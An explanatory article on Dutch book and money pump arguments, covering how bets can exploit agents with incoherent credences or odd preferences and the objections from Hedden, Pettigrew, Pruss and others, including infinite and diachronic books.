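# Can agents with unusual credences or indifferences be exploited through bets?

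## What does it mean to exploit an agent through bets?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that has beliefs, prefers some outcomes to others and acts on both. Someone exploits an agent through bets by offering bets that the agent's own beliefs and preferences lead it to accept, and that leave it worse off. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used this possibility to test beliefs. If a person's confidence in various propositions would lead her to accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, her confidence seems to be at fault, not just the bets. Later writers applied similar tests to preferences and to how beliefs change over time. However, "worse off" can mean several things, and an agent may be vulnerable to one kind of loss but not another.

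### Credences, utilities and prices

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow somewhat more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, in the form that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave them in 1933:

- No proposition has a probability below 0.
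- A tautology (a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it will not") has probability 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

The probability axioms require an agent with credence 0.6 in rain to have credence 0.4 in no rain. They do not settle whether 0.6 is a sensible credence. An agent with credence 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain is just as coherent, even under a black sky. Standard credences are coherent and also fit the evidence the parties share. The ordinary bettor on the other side of the bet has standard credences.

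An agent needs a utility function as well as beliefs to decide what to do. The utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the agent's credence that each outcome will come about. According to the standard theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility, so that dollars can stand in for utilities. A ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. If an agent with credence 0.6 in rain buys the ticket for 50 cents, it gains 50 cents if it rains and loses 50 cents if it doesn't, so its expected gain is 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.10. At 70 cents, buying has an expected loss of 10 cents, so the agent would rather sell the ticket. (Selling the ticket means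 taking the money now and promising to pay $1 if it rains, which amounts to betting against rain.) At 60 cents, the expected gain is zero whether the agent buys or sells, so 60 cents is its betting price for rain, the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell the $1 ticket.

If a ticket pays S dollars when a proposition is true, and the agent's credence in that proposition is q, the ticket's price is qS. The buyer gains S − qS if the proposition is true and loses qS if it is false. For any stake S, the average of these results, weighted by q and 1 − q, is zero.

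The bookie offers the bets, choosing the propositions, the size of the stakes and which side the agent takes. The agent posts the odds, and the bookie looks for a combination of bets that makes him money. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that these roles are reversed at the racetrack, where the bookie posts the odds and the public chooses among them.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. In a simple example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has credence 0.51 in rain and also 0.51 in no rain. It will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each, so the bookie sells it both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses two cents whether or not it rains, although each price was fair by its own credences. Had both credences been 0.49, the bookie would have bought the two tickets from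 the agent for 98 cents and collected the $1. The bookie also sets the stakes, and with $1,000 tickets the agent would lose $20.

A money pump is the counterpart for preferences. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with something it likes less than what it started with. In the usual example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C and pays a cent to swap C for B, another cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again but has three cents less.

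### Where the idea came from

The argument goes back to "Truth and Probability", an essay that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 and that was published in 1931, after his death (Galavotti, *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*). Ramsey held that if a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choices would depend on how the options were presented to him. Such a person, he added, could have "a book made against him by a cunning better" and would then lose whatever happened. Ramsey wrote little more on the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* attributes a good deal of later confusion to this brevity, since the remark leaves open whether he saw the loss as the fault in such beliefs or as a symptom of it.

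Bruno de Finetti made the idea central to his theory of probability, which he set out mainly in *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937). He equated degrees of belief with betting odds and called them "coherent" only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Most writers now use the word for credences that obey the probability axioms. Two theorems together show that, given suitable restrictions on the bets, credences obey the axioms if and only if they are safe from Dutch books, so the two usages pick out the same credences.

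The idea is older than the term "dutch book", which Hájek finds in a 1955 paper by R. Sherman Lehman. Lehman credits the term to bookmakers. Some people derive it from seventeenth-century Dutch merchants' reputation for sharp dealing, but this is guesswork.

### Four things "exploited" can mean

The agent that pays $1.02 for a certain dollar suffers a sure loss, a loss in every possible outcome. The agent loses only if the parties place and settle the bets, and it may never meet anyone who proposes them. Whether a loss is sure also depends on which outcomes count as possible. On a common philosophical view, water could not have been anything other than H₂O, so a bet that it is something else loses in every possible world. Yet a person who has never studied chemistry may reasonably give that bet some chance of winning. Hájek therefore says a Dutch book should reveal a defect internal to the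 agent's credences, one the agent could in principle detect by reasoning alone. The credences of 0.51 and 0.51 clearly have a defect of this kind.

A milder problem than a sure loss is a possible loss with no possible gain. Consider an agent with credence 0 in rain, in a place where it sometimes rains. It values the rain ticket at zero, so it is willing to promise the bookie $1 if it rains and take nothing in return. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent on the weather, because credences of 0 and 1 obey the axioms, but it has accepted a bet that it can lose and cannot win. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, allows that such a result may count as a defective outcome alongside the sure loss, and notes that it is used in arguments for "strict coherence", the stronger demand that an agent give credence 1 only to propositions that cannot be false. The charge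 is weaker than that of a sure loss, because by the agent's own credences the promise has an expected cost of zero.

A bet can also have an expected loss by someone else's probabilities but not by the agent's own. Suppose the shared evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in rain, but the agent's credence is 0.9. The agent is coherent, and it will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. The bookie, whose credence is 0.6, values the ticket at 60 cents, so he expects the agent to lose 30 cents on average. The agent may well come out ahead on a single ticket, since it gains ten cents if it rains. But if the agent buys such a ticket on each of a hundred days and rain falls on sixty of them, it will spend $90 and collect $60.

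An expected loss is calculated from a set of probabilities, and the two parties use different ones. At a price of 75 cents, the agent and the bookie each expect to gain 15 cents on the ticket, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. To call the agent exploited in this sense, we must also claim that the bookie's credences are better, for instance because they fit the evidence, and that claim doesn't follow from the axioms of probability.

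These kinds of loss also shouldn't be ranked by how certain they are, because a likely loss can be worse than a sure one. Hájek compares a sure loss of one penny with a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Any sensible person would pay the penny to avoid the second. An agent could be immune to every Dutch book and still take gambles like the second.

Finally, an agent can lose money without losing anything it values. A racegoer who knowingly pays $1.02 for a dollar's worth of tickets, because the afternoon's excitement is worth more to him than two cents, has no complaint. Armendt remarks of such cases that a net outlay is no objection if the agent receives net value for it. An agent's utility function might also attach no value to money in some outcomes. If the agent doesn't care what it owns when it rains, it will sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for a single cent. The sale leaves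 it 99 cents poorer if it rains, which doesn't matter to it, and a cent richer if it stays dry, which does, so its expected utility goes up. A person who was counting on that money in the rain would judge the trade very differently, but by his own values rather than the agent's.

### Why the bookie has no inside information

The bookie in these arguments may know the agent's prices, but he knows nothing about the world that the agent does not. Without this restriction, any uncertain agent could be exploited. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow, and so will buy or sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If a bookie has already seen tomorrow's weather and knows it will rain, he buys the ticket and the agent loses 40 cents. If he knows it will be dry, he sells the agent the ticket and the agent loses 60 cents. The agent would lose something at any credence strictly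 between 0 and 1, even if its credences were coherent and fitted its evidence. The loss therefore shows only that the agent knew less than the bookie.

A Dutch book is one fixed set of bets that loses the agent money in every outcome. The informed bookie's bets are not a Dutch book, even though the agent loses in both wet and dry weather, because the bookie offers different bets in each. The ticket he buys on the eve of a wet day would have made the agent 60 cents had the day been dry. In Hájek's account, a bookie who knows the results can fleece the agent in the actual circumstances, but that knowledge does not let him guarantee a loss in all circumstances. The bookie's motives do not matter either, since a fool or a well-wisher who sold the agent the two 51-cent tickets would cause the same two-cent loss as a swindler.

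Another reason for the restriction is that an agent's betting prices may not reflect its credences when the other side may know more. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, opens with de Finetti's admission that people who accept bets against an agent may have better information than it has, or may already know the outcome. A sensible agent therefore treats the other side's eagerness to bet as evidence against taking the bet. Morris works out the effect for two people considering a bet on an election, who have different initial opinions and some private evidence each. Without private evidence, they would bet at any price between their two probabilities. With it, in his worked example, they bet only if one person's initial odds are more than four times the other's. So someone who starts at 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1) and someone who starts at 50 per cent (1 to 1) never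 bet, although without private evidence a price of 60 cents on the dollar would have suited both.

People who suspect that the bookie knows more than they do may refuse to bet either way over a whole range of prices, and an observer could no longer infer their credences from their bets. If the agent can assume that the bookie knows nothing extra, the offer of a bet gives no evidence about the weather, and a price of 60 cents can still indicate a credence of 0.6.

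### The idealisations

Inferring an agent's betting prices from her credences requires assumptions that hold only roughly for real agents. One assumption is that utility is linear in money, so that the hundredth dollar is worth as much as the first. In Hájek's counterexample, a person who needs exactly $1 for the bus home will gamble at poor odds for a chance of getting it, so her prices depend on her need for the fare as well as her credences. Keeping the stakes small often makes the assumption more realistic. Theorists can also state the bets in units of utility instead of dollars, though this raises other difficulties.

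Another assumption is that the agent bets at its stated prices. In the scenario Armendt describes, the agent announces its odds and commits to accepting bets at those odds for stakes of any size. It also buys and sells at the same price, and it values a bundle of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each one separately. Many of the arguments also assume that the agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no human does.

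Critics have challenged all of these assumptions. The simplest challenge is that an agent can decline to bet. Someone with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain would lose two cents if she paid 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, but she can avoid the loss by refusing the bets.

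## Must an agent whose credences break the rules of probability lose money?

By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting prices break any of the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses the agent money in every outcome. The agent can still decline to bet, so the theorem does not imply that incoherent agents will go broke. The Dutch book argument uses the theorem to argue that credences should obey the axioms, and it assumes that an agent's betting price for a $1 ticket equals its credence. Some incoherent agents have good reason to reject this assumption, and they avoid the guaranteed loss.

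### The bets for each axiom

The proof of the theorem shows how a bookie can construct bets that exploit such an agent. For example, one axiom forbids probabilities below 0. Suppose an agent violates it by setting a price of minus 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The bookie buys the ticket from the agent at that price, which means the agent pays him 10 cents to take it. The agent loses 10 cents if it stays dry and $1.10 if it rains.

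Another axiom gives every tautology a probability of 1. If the agent's price for a ticket on "it will rain or it will not" is 90 cents, the bookie buys the ticket and collects $1, so the agent loses 10 cents. If the price is $1.10, the bookie sells the agent the ticket instead, and the agent again loses 10 cents.

For the additivity axiom, suppose A and B are horses in the same race, so they cannot both win. The agent's price is 30 cents for a ticket on A, 30 cents for a ticket on B, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays if either of them wins. The bookie sells it the 80-cent ticket and buys the other two. The agent's results, in cents, are:

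| Agent's bet | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A or B" for 80 | +20 | +20 | −80 |
| Sells A for 30 | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| Sells B for 30 | +30 | −70 | +30 |
| Total | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The agent pays 80 cents and receives 60, so it loses 20 cents. If its price for "A or B" were lower than the sum of the other two prices, the bookie would reverse each bet. The agent with the two 51-cent tickets had this kind of fault. An agent that prices rain and no rain at 60 cents each pays $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar, so it also loses 20 cents.

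John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955. If an agent's betting prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. If the prices are treated as probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero. The expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so it is also zero. A set that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value.

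The argument needs the converse because a sure loss is a reason to be coherent only if coherence prevents it. If bookies could exploit coherent agents too, the loss would not be a problem specific to incoherent ones.

The converse also depends on what we count as a sure loss. The statement "if this ball is red, then something is red" must be true, but it is not a tautology of propositional logic. An agent can therefore value a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true at 90 cents without breaking the axioms in their weakest form. If it sells the ticket at that price, it is certain to lose 10 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several remedies, such as strengthening the axiom about tautologies or restricting the bets. The limit to a finite set of bets also matters, because infinitely many bets can exploit even a coherent agent. Bets made at different times can do so too if the agent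 changes its credences badly.

### Sure gains

Hájek pointed out that a similar argument seems to support incoherence. An agent that prices $1 tickets on rain and on no rain at 60 cents each is as willing to sell them as to buy them. If somebody buys both for $1.20, the agent pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever the weather. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". For bets at an agent's exact prices, Czech books are available to all incoherent agents and to no coherent ones. So the possibility of a sure gain seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

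He fixes this by considering all the bets that an agent finds fair or favourable, instead of just the fair ones. Incoherent agents are still open to sure losses, and coherent agents still are not, because a set of bets that a coherent agent finds fair or favourable can't have a negative expected value. But coherent agents can now make sure gains too, so only the sure loss is peculiar to incoherent agents. For example, a coherent agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain will pay 50 cents for the rain ticket and 30 cents for the other, which gets it a certain dollar for 80 cents.

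Some defenders of the argument rule out refusals to bet by imagining a contest in which the agent has to post prices, and an opponent who wants to make as much money as possible chooses the stakes and the sides. An agent that posted incoherent prices would lose heavily. This gives the agent a reason to post coherent prices, but no obvious reason to change its credences. It could keep them and post prices that don't match, much as a seller can ask for more than she thinks a house is worth.

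### An incoherent agent that refuses the book

Brian Hedden's objection in *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013) applies even to an agent that has no dislike of gambling, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and accepts any bet that its credences support. Hedden asks which bets those are. Decision theory's general answer is the rule of maximising expected utility. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) explains that Hedden thinks incoherent agents should follow this rule too.

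For the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, buying the rain ticket for 60 cents would gain 40 cents if it rains and lose 60 cents if it doesn't. The agent values this bet at 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60 = −$0.12, so it refuses. At a price of x dollars, the value is 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x, which is zero when x is 0.5. The agent's betting price is therefore 50 cents for each ticket, so it pays $1 for the pair and gets $1 back whether or not it rains.

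In general, an agent that follows the expected utility rule has this betting price for a $1 ticket on A:

credence in A ÷ (credence in A + credence in not-A)

The price equals the credence in A only if the credences in A and not-A sum to 1 (or the credence in A is 0). Hedden calls the requirement that they sum to 1 "Negation Coherence". This requirement follows from the axioms on tautologies and additivity, so a Dutch book argument that equates prices with credences assumes part of its conclusion.

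One could object that expected utility makes no sense without coherent probabilities. Hedden replies that the formula still gives a number when we put incoherent credences into it. The reason for using the formula also still seems to apply, since an agent should give more weight to results it is more confident of.

His objection does not apply to every incoherent agent. Suppose our racegoing agent has credences of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.8 in "A or B", and credences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 in their negations. Each pair sums to 1, so the expected utility rule gives prices of 30, 30 and 80 cents. The agent accepts all three bets in the table and loses 20 cents.

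Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, worked out which incoherent agents escape. They consider agents with opinions about finitely many propositions, for whom the price formula never requires dividing by zero. If credences run from 0 to 1, such an agent is immune to Dutch books when it meets two conditions:

- It has credence 0 in contradictions.
- For any exclusive A and B, the prices that the formula gives for A and for B add up to the price it gives for "A or B".

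The agent with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain meets both conditions, provided that it has no opinions about anything else. (Its credence in the tautology "rain or no rain" can be any positive number, since the price will be $1 in any case.)

But an agent that violates Negation Coherence can still be exploited. In an example from Wroński and Godziszewski, an agent has credence 1/3 in each of three exclusive possibilities and credence 1/2 in each pair, so its credences in a possibility and its negation sum to 5/6. The formula gives a price of 40 cents for a single possibility and 60 cents for a pair. The bookie can sell the agent tickets on two of the possibilities for 80 cents in total, buy a ticket on that pair from the agent for 60 cents, and make 20 cents.

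Whether a bookie can exploit an agent is therefore a poor guide to how incoherent the agent is. Another of their agents satisfies Negation Coherence and has credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three exclusive possibilities that cover every case. This agent is very nearly coherent, yet it will pay $1.001 for the three tickets and lose a tenth of a cent, while the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses nothing.

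### Bad choices without a bookie

In the milder of his two replies to Hedden, Pettigrew says that an incoherent agent may either price tickets at its credences or follow the expected utility rule. To show that the first policy can be reasonable, he describes Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that tomorrow will be dry. Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and Esther has 0.99. Under the expected utility rule, each should be willing to pay up to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to the outcome in which she loses. But Dima could sensibly refuse to risk $99 for a gain of $1 that she thinks very unlikely.

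In other cases, pricing bets by one's credences looks foolish. An agent with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would pay $98 for a $100 ticket on either. It would risk $98 to gain $2, even though it is as confident that the ticket will lose as that it will win.

If both policies are permissible, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is at least permitted to pay $1.20 for a dollar. Pettigrew thinks credences that even permit a sure loss are irrational. This restores the Dutch book argument, but only for people who accept that pricing bets at one's credences is permissible, and Hedden doesn't. Pettigrew would prefer a more secure foundation for the argument.

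His other reply grants Hedden the expected utility rule and looks for a different kind of bad choice. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible outcome. Accepting a Dutch book is bad because refusing it dominates accepting it, so an agent that can't be Dutch-booked but chooses other dominated options is no better off.

We can apply his method to the agent with credence 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in no rain and 1 in the tautology. We offer it a choice of two gifts. One is $10 whatever the weather, which the agent values at 1 × 10 = 10. The other is $9 if it rains and $8.90 if it doesn't, which it values at 0.6 × 9 + 0.6 × 8.90 = 10.74. It takes the second gift and ends up at least a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first.

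Pettigrew's own example uses the agent that Hedden had offered as proof that incoherent credences need not be exploitable. There are three possible worlds. The agent has credence 0.7 in the first, 0.8 in "the first or the second", and 0 in every proposition that is false in the first world, including "the third" and "the second or the third". It will never accept a bet that loses in the first world, because it gives no weight to the outcome in which the bet would win. Since a Dutch book has to lose in every world, no bookie can make one against this agent.

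Pettigrew offers the agent one option worth 78, 77 and 77 in the three worlds, and another worth 74, 74 and 75. The agent values the first at 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 and the second at 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2, so it chooses the second, even though the first is worth more in every world.

He then proves that the expected utility rule always ranks a dominating option higher if and only if the agent's credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and no greater than 1. An agent with credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in no rain and 0.6 in the tautology meets this condition. Its expected utilities are all 0.6 times those of a coherent agent with credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the two agents always make the same choices.

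To show that the scaled-down agent can also be made to lose money, Pettigrew returns to Dima. Her case suggests that an agent with credence 0 in the negation of a proposition should price a bet on that proposition at its credence in the proposition. The scaled-down agent has credence 0 in contradictions, so it should sell a $1 ticket on the tautology for 60 cents, and it loses 40 cents. This step is weaker than the rest because it requires the agent to drop the expected utility rule in just the case where the rule would have prevented the loss. If the agent sticks to the rule, it behaves exactly like a coherent agent and loses no money through its incoherence.

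### Other ways to compute expected utility

The agent undervalued the certain $10 because it treated the $10 as a single outcome and the other gift as two, and its credences in those two outcomes sum to 1.2. A coherent agent would value each gift the same however it grouped the outcomes.

How finely an agent divides the outcomes can even reverse a choice. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But when he also considers the wind, he has credence 0.2 in each of the two rainy outcomes and 0.3 in each of the two dry ones. He must buy one of two $4 tickets. One pays $10 if it rains, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. If he ignores the wind, his expected profit is $2 on the rain ticket and zero on the other. If he counts all four outcomes, it is zero on the rain ticket and $2 on the other. Hedden concludes that the man's credences are irrational.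 Pettigrew thinks a natural conclusion is that the man may follow either calculation.

A fixed rule for grouping outcomes would remove the ambiguity. Pruss (2014) suggested that an agent comparing several bets should use the largest groups of outcomes within which each bet pays a constant amount. Under this rule, the man should ignore the wind. The agent also chooses correctly between the gifts, because the agent now splits both by the weather and values them at 12 and 10.74. However, the agent values the certain $10 at 12 in this comparison but at only 10 when comparing it with a certain $9. Pruss also accepted that some incoherent agents would remain open to Dutch books.

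In *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, Pruss (2021) values gambles with a "level set integral", which sums over the possible amounts of money instead of the outcomes. For a gamble that can only gain, he goes up from zero in small steps, multiplies the size of each step by the agent's credence that the gamble will pay more than the amount reached, and adds the results. In the version Pruss (2019) discussed on his blog, losses count the same way but with a minus sign.

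Our agent is certain of getting at least $8.90 from the worse gift and has credence 0.6 in getting the last 10 cents. It therefore values that gift at 1 × $8.90 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $8.96 and correctly prefers the $10. The method requires the agent's credences to be monotone, meaning that it is never more confident in a proposition than in something the proposition entails. The credences need not be additive.

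Pruss (2019) points out that an agent using this method will never accept a single gamble that loses in every outcome. But a bookie can offer the bets in a book one at a time. Each of the racegoing agent's three bets has only two results, so the level set integral still assigns it a value of zero. If the agent assesses each bet separately, it accepts all three and loses 20 cents.

Pruss (2019) therefore distinguishes between valuing a new bet alone and valuing it together with the bets the agent already holds. Suppose the racegoing agent has bought the ticket on "A or B" for 80 cents, and the bookie now offers it 30 cents for a ticket on A. With both bets, it would gain 50 cents if B wins and lose 50 cents otherwise. It values this combination at 0.3 × $0.50 − 0.7 × $0.50 = −$0.20 and its present position at zero, so it declines.

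More generally, if the agent accepts a bet only when doing so does not lower the total value of its bets, that total never falls below zero. A complete Dutch book has a negative value, so the agent never ends up holding one. Pruss claims that his method lets an incoherent agent escape all Dutch book arguments and some dominance arguments.

In exchange, the agent has to give up additivity in its values. It is willing to sell the ticket on A for 30 cents when it holds nothing else, but not after buying the ticket on "A or B". People who are short of money often behave like this, because a second risk can be more than they can afford. But this agent values every dollar equally, so its reluctance comes entirely from its credences. Asking whether this reluctance is a defect is therefore much the same as asking whether the agent should have obeyed the additivity axiom.

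### Does the book only reveal an inconsistency?

Many philosophers think a Dutch book matters because it vividly displays an inconsistency in the agent's opinions, rather than because the agent loses money. Some find this view in Ramsey. The racegoing agent values a ticket on A and a ticket on B at 60 cents together but a single ticket on "A or B" at 80 cents, even though the pair pays exactly what the single ticket pays. Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency, and the agent would have it even if there were no bookies.

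In a 1996 paper, David Christensen argued that the fault lies in the credences alone. On his account, a credence sanctions certain odds as fair, whether or not the person would ever bet at them. Incoherent credences sanction a set of bets that cannot all be fair, because together they are certain to lose. This would be a logical defect, comparable to believing a contradiction.

The argument has trouble justifying additivity, because bets that are fair separately may not be fair together. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 gambles but not both, since he could lose both and have to walk. In 2004, Christensen therefore restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value nothing but money and value every dollar equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent because they sanction bets that are sure to lose, and that if the credences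 themselves are defective, they must be defective in everyone.

Patrick Maher objected in 1997 to a related argument by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who identified a person's credences with the odds she regards as fair. They tried to explain fairness through a basic notion of advantage, without relying on preference or utility, and Maher argued that this fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar objection to Christensen. A credence sanctions a bet only in combination with some view about what is worth having. The simple agent's problem comes from both its credences and its preferences, so we can't blame the credences alone and then conclude that they are also defective in agents who want other things.

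Hedden's objection also applies to this reading. If the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain uses the expected utility rule, it does not regard 60 cents as a fair price for the rain ticket. Anyone who insists that its credence justifies that price is assuming Negation Coherence again.

Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, makes the comparison with logic more exact. In logic, a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes all of them true. Mahtani proposes that an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. On this account, the arguments for the probability axioms succeed. She leaves open whether a similar argument exists for how credences should change. But because her test concerns the bets an agent would accept as fair, it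 still requires some link between credences and prices.

The inconsistency reading answers the complaint that an agent can refuse to bet, since refusing does not change how it values the tickets. But it does not show that incoherent credences are defective no matter how an agent uses them. An agent with incoherent credences is inconsistent in this sense if its prices equal its credences and it values a set of bets at the sum of their separate values.

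### Infinitely many bets

The additivity axiom covers two mutually exclusive propositions, and applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number. Countable additivity extends it to infinite lists. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are mutually exclusive, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each.

In a lottery that picks one whole number, with no number favoured over any other, an agent might be certain that some number will win and have credence 0 in each particular number. Its credences are finitely additive, but they sum to 0 across all the numbers, and countable additivity requires that sum to be 1. If it had the same positive credence in every number, however small, the credences in enough of them would sum to more than 1. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage both refused to make countable additivity a requirement of rationality. The lottery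 suggests a reason, since treating all the numbers alike seems acceptable and countable additivity forbids it.

No finite set of bets guarantees this agent a loss, because it obeys the ordinary axioms, but an infinite set does. The agent pays $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if any number wins, which is a fair price by its credences. For each number, it also promises the bookie $1 if that number wins, and it charges nothing for the promise because it has credence 0 that it will have to pay. One number wins, so the agent collects $1 from its ticket, pays the bookie $1, and has lost the $1 it paid for the ticket.

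Nobody can place and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical. Vann McGee raised a further difficulty in 1999, when he described an infinite book against an agent whose credences are countably additive. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, reports the bets, which concern repeated tosses of a coin that the agent believes is fair:

- In bet 1, the agent loses $1 if the first toss is heads and wins $3 if it is tails.
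- In bet 2, it loses $4 if the first toss is tails and wins $12 if the first tails comes on the second toss.
- In bet 3, it loses $12 if the first tails comes on the second toss and wins $32 if it comes on the third.

The series continues in this way, with each bet taking back what the agent won on the bet before and offering a larger prize if tails first comes one toss later. Each bet has an expected gain of $1. For bet 2, this is ¼ × $12 − ½ × $4 = $1. But the agent loses $1 on the whole series however the coin lands. If the first toss is tails, it wins $3 and then loses $4. If tails first comes later, it loses $1 on bet 1, and the next bet after its one win cancels that win. If tails never comes, it loses $1 on bet 1 and neither wins nor loses anything on the other bets.

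Pettigrew concluded in a 2020 book that a sure loss from infinitely many bets does not show that an agent is irrational, since sensible credences about a coin are also open to such a loss. Lopez-Wild replies that we should exclude McGee's series because its stakes grow without limit. He cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which allows infinite sets of bets only if the running total of gains and losses stays within some fixed bound. Under this restriction, an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its credences fail to be countably additive. The lottery book meets this restriction because the agent is never more than a dollar down.

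Lopez-Wild also states the restriction in another way, which works less well than the fixed bound. He would allow an infinite set of bets if the expected value of the first n bets approaches the expected value of the whole set as n grows. McGee's series fails this test, since the expected value of the first n bets is n dollars and the whole series is worth −$1. But the lottery book fails it too if we use the agent's own credences, since the agent values every finite part of the book at zero and the whole at −$1. The test would therefore exclude the book that the argument depends on.

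Lopez-Wild defends bounded stakes as realistic because any real gambler has limited money. But a real gambler can also make only a limited number of bets, and under that limit de Finetti's agent is as safe as anyone whose credences are countably additive.

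## Can an agent be exploited through the way its credences change?

An agent can have coherent credences every day and still face a sure loss, because a bookie may be able to exploit the way its credences change from one day to the next. The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization. After learning E, the agent's new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. That conditional credence is its old credence that H and E are both true, divided by its old credence in E.

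The philosopher David Lewis worked out a Dutch book against agents that plan to update their credences by any rule other than conditionalization. He wrote it up in 1972 as a course handout, believing the argument was already well known, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with his permission. Lewis's own text, *Why conditionalize?*, did not appear until 1999.

### A book in two stages

Suppose an agent will look at a barometer tonight. Its credence that the barometer will fall is 0.5. Its credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 given a fall and 0.2 given no fall, so its overall credence in rain is 0.4. These credences are coherent. But the agent plans to keep its credence in rain at 0.4 whatever the barometer shows, although conditionalization would require raising it to 0.6 after a fall.

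The bookie offers it these trades:

- Today, the agent pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The bookie will take the ticket back and refund the 60 cents if the barometer doesn't fall.
- Today, it also pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls.
- Tonight, if the barometer has fallen, it sells the rain ticket back to the bookie for 40 cents.

Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time. For the first ticket, the agent has credence 0.3 that the barometer will fall and it will rain, so the chance of winning $1 is worth 30 cents. The chance of a 60-cent refund is worth another 30 cents. The results, in cents, are:

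| Trade | Barometer falls | Barometer doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the rain ticket for 60 | −60 | 0 (refund) |
| Sells it back for 40 | +40 | no trade |
| Buys the barometer ticket for 10 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The weather makes no difference, because by tomorrow the agent no longer holds the rain ticket. The barometer ticket spreads the loss over both outcomes. Without it, the agent would lose 20 cents after a fall and nothing otherwise. In general, the agent loses the gap between the two credences in H multiplied by its credence in E, which here is 0.2 × $0.50, or 10 cents. If it planned to raise its credence in rain above 0.6 after a fall, the bookie would reverse every trade.

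Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that, conversely, no bookie can make a book of this kind against an agent that has coherent credences and conditionalizes. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, explains that a bookie who bets with such an agent on both days can't get any result that he couldn't get by betting only today. If the barometer agent conditionalized, it would trade the rain ticket for 60 cents after a fall. It will already trade at that price today, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall, so waiting gains the bookie nothing. And no finite set of bets made on a single day can guarantee a coherent agent a loss.

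### What the bookie and the agent must know

The bookie must know at the start whether the agent's planned credence is too low or too high, because this determines whether he sells or buys the first ticket. The book therefore requires an agent with a plan. Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that it does not work against an agent with no fixed rule, which might look at the barometer, think it over and end up at 0.4. Its credences would change in exactly the same way as those of an agent that had planned the change, but nobody could have arranged a guaranteed loss in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the argument is at most a reason not to plan to depart from conditionalization. Skyrms agrees that the argument does not show that an agent needs an updating rule at all.

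The theorem also requires the possible pieces of evidence to exclude one another. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows that without this assumption even conditionalizers can lose. Suppose a prize is behind door A, B or C, and the agent has credence 1/3 in each. A stagehand who knows where the prize is will tell the agent either "not A" or "not C", which are both true if the prize is behind B. Conditionalizing on either raises the agent's credence in B to 1/2. A bookie can therefore pay the agent $2 beforehand for a ticket that pays $6 if the prize is behind B, then sell it back for $3 afterwards, so the agent loses $1.

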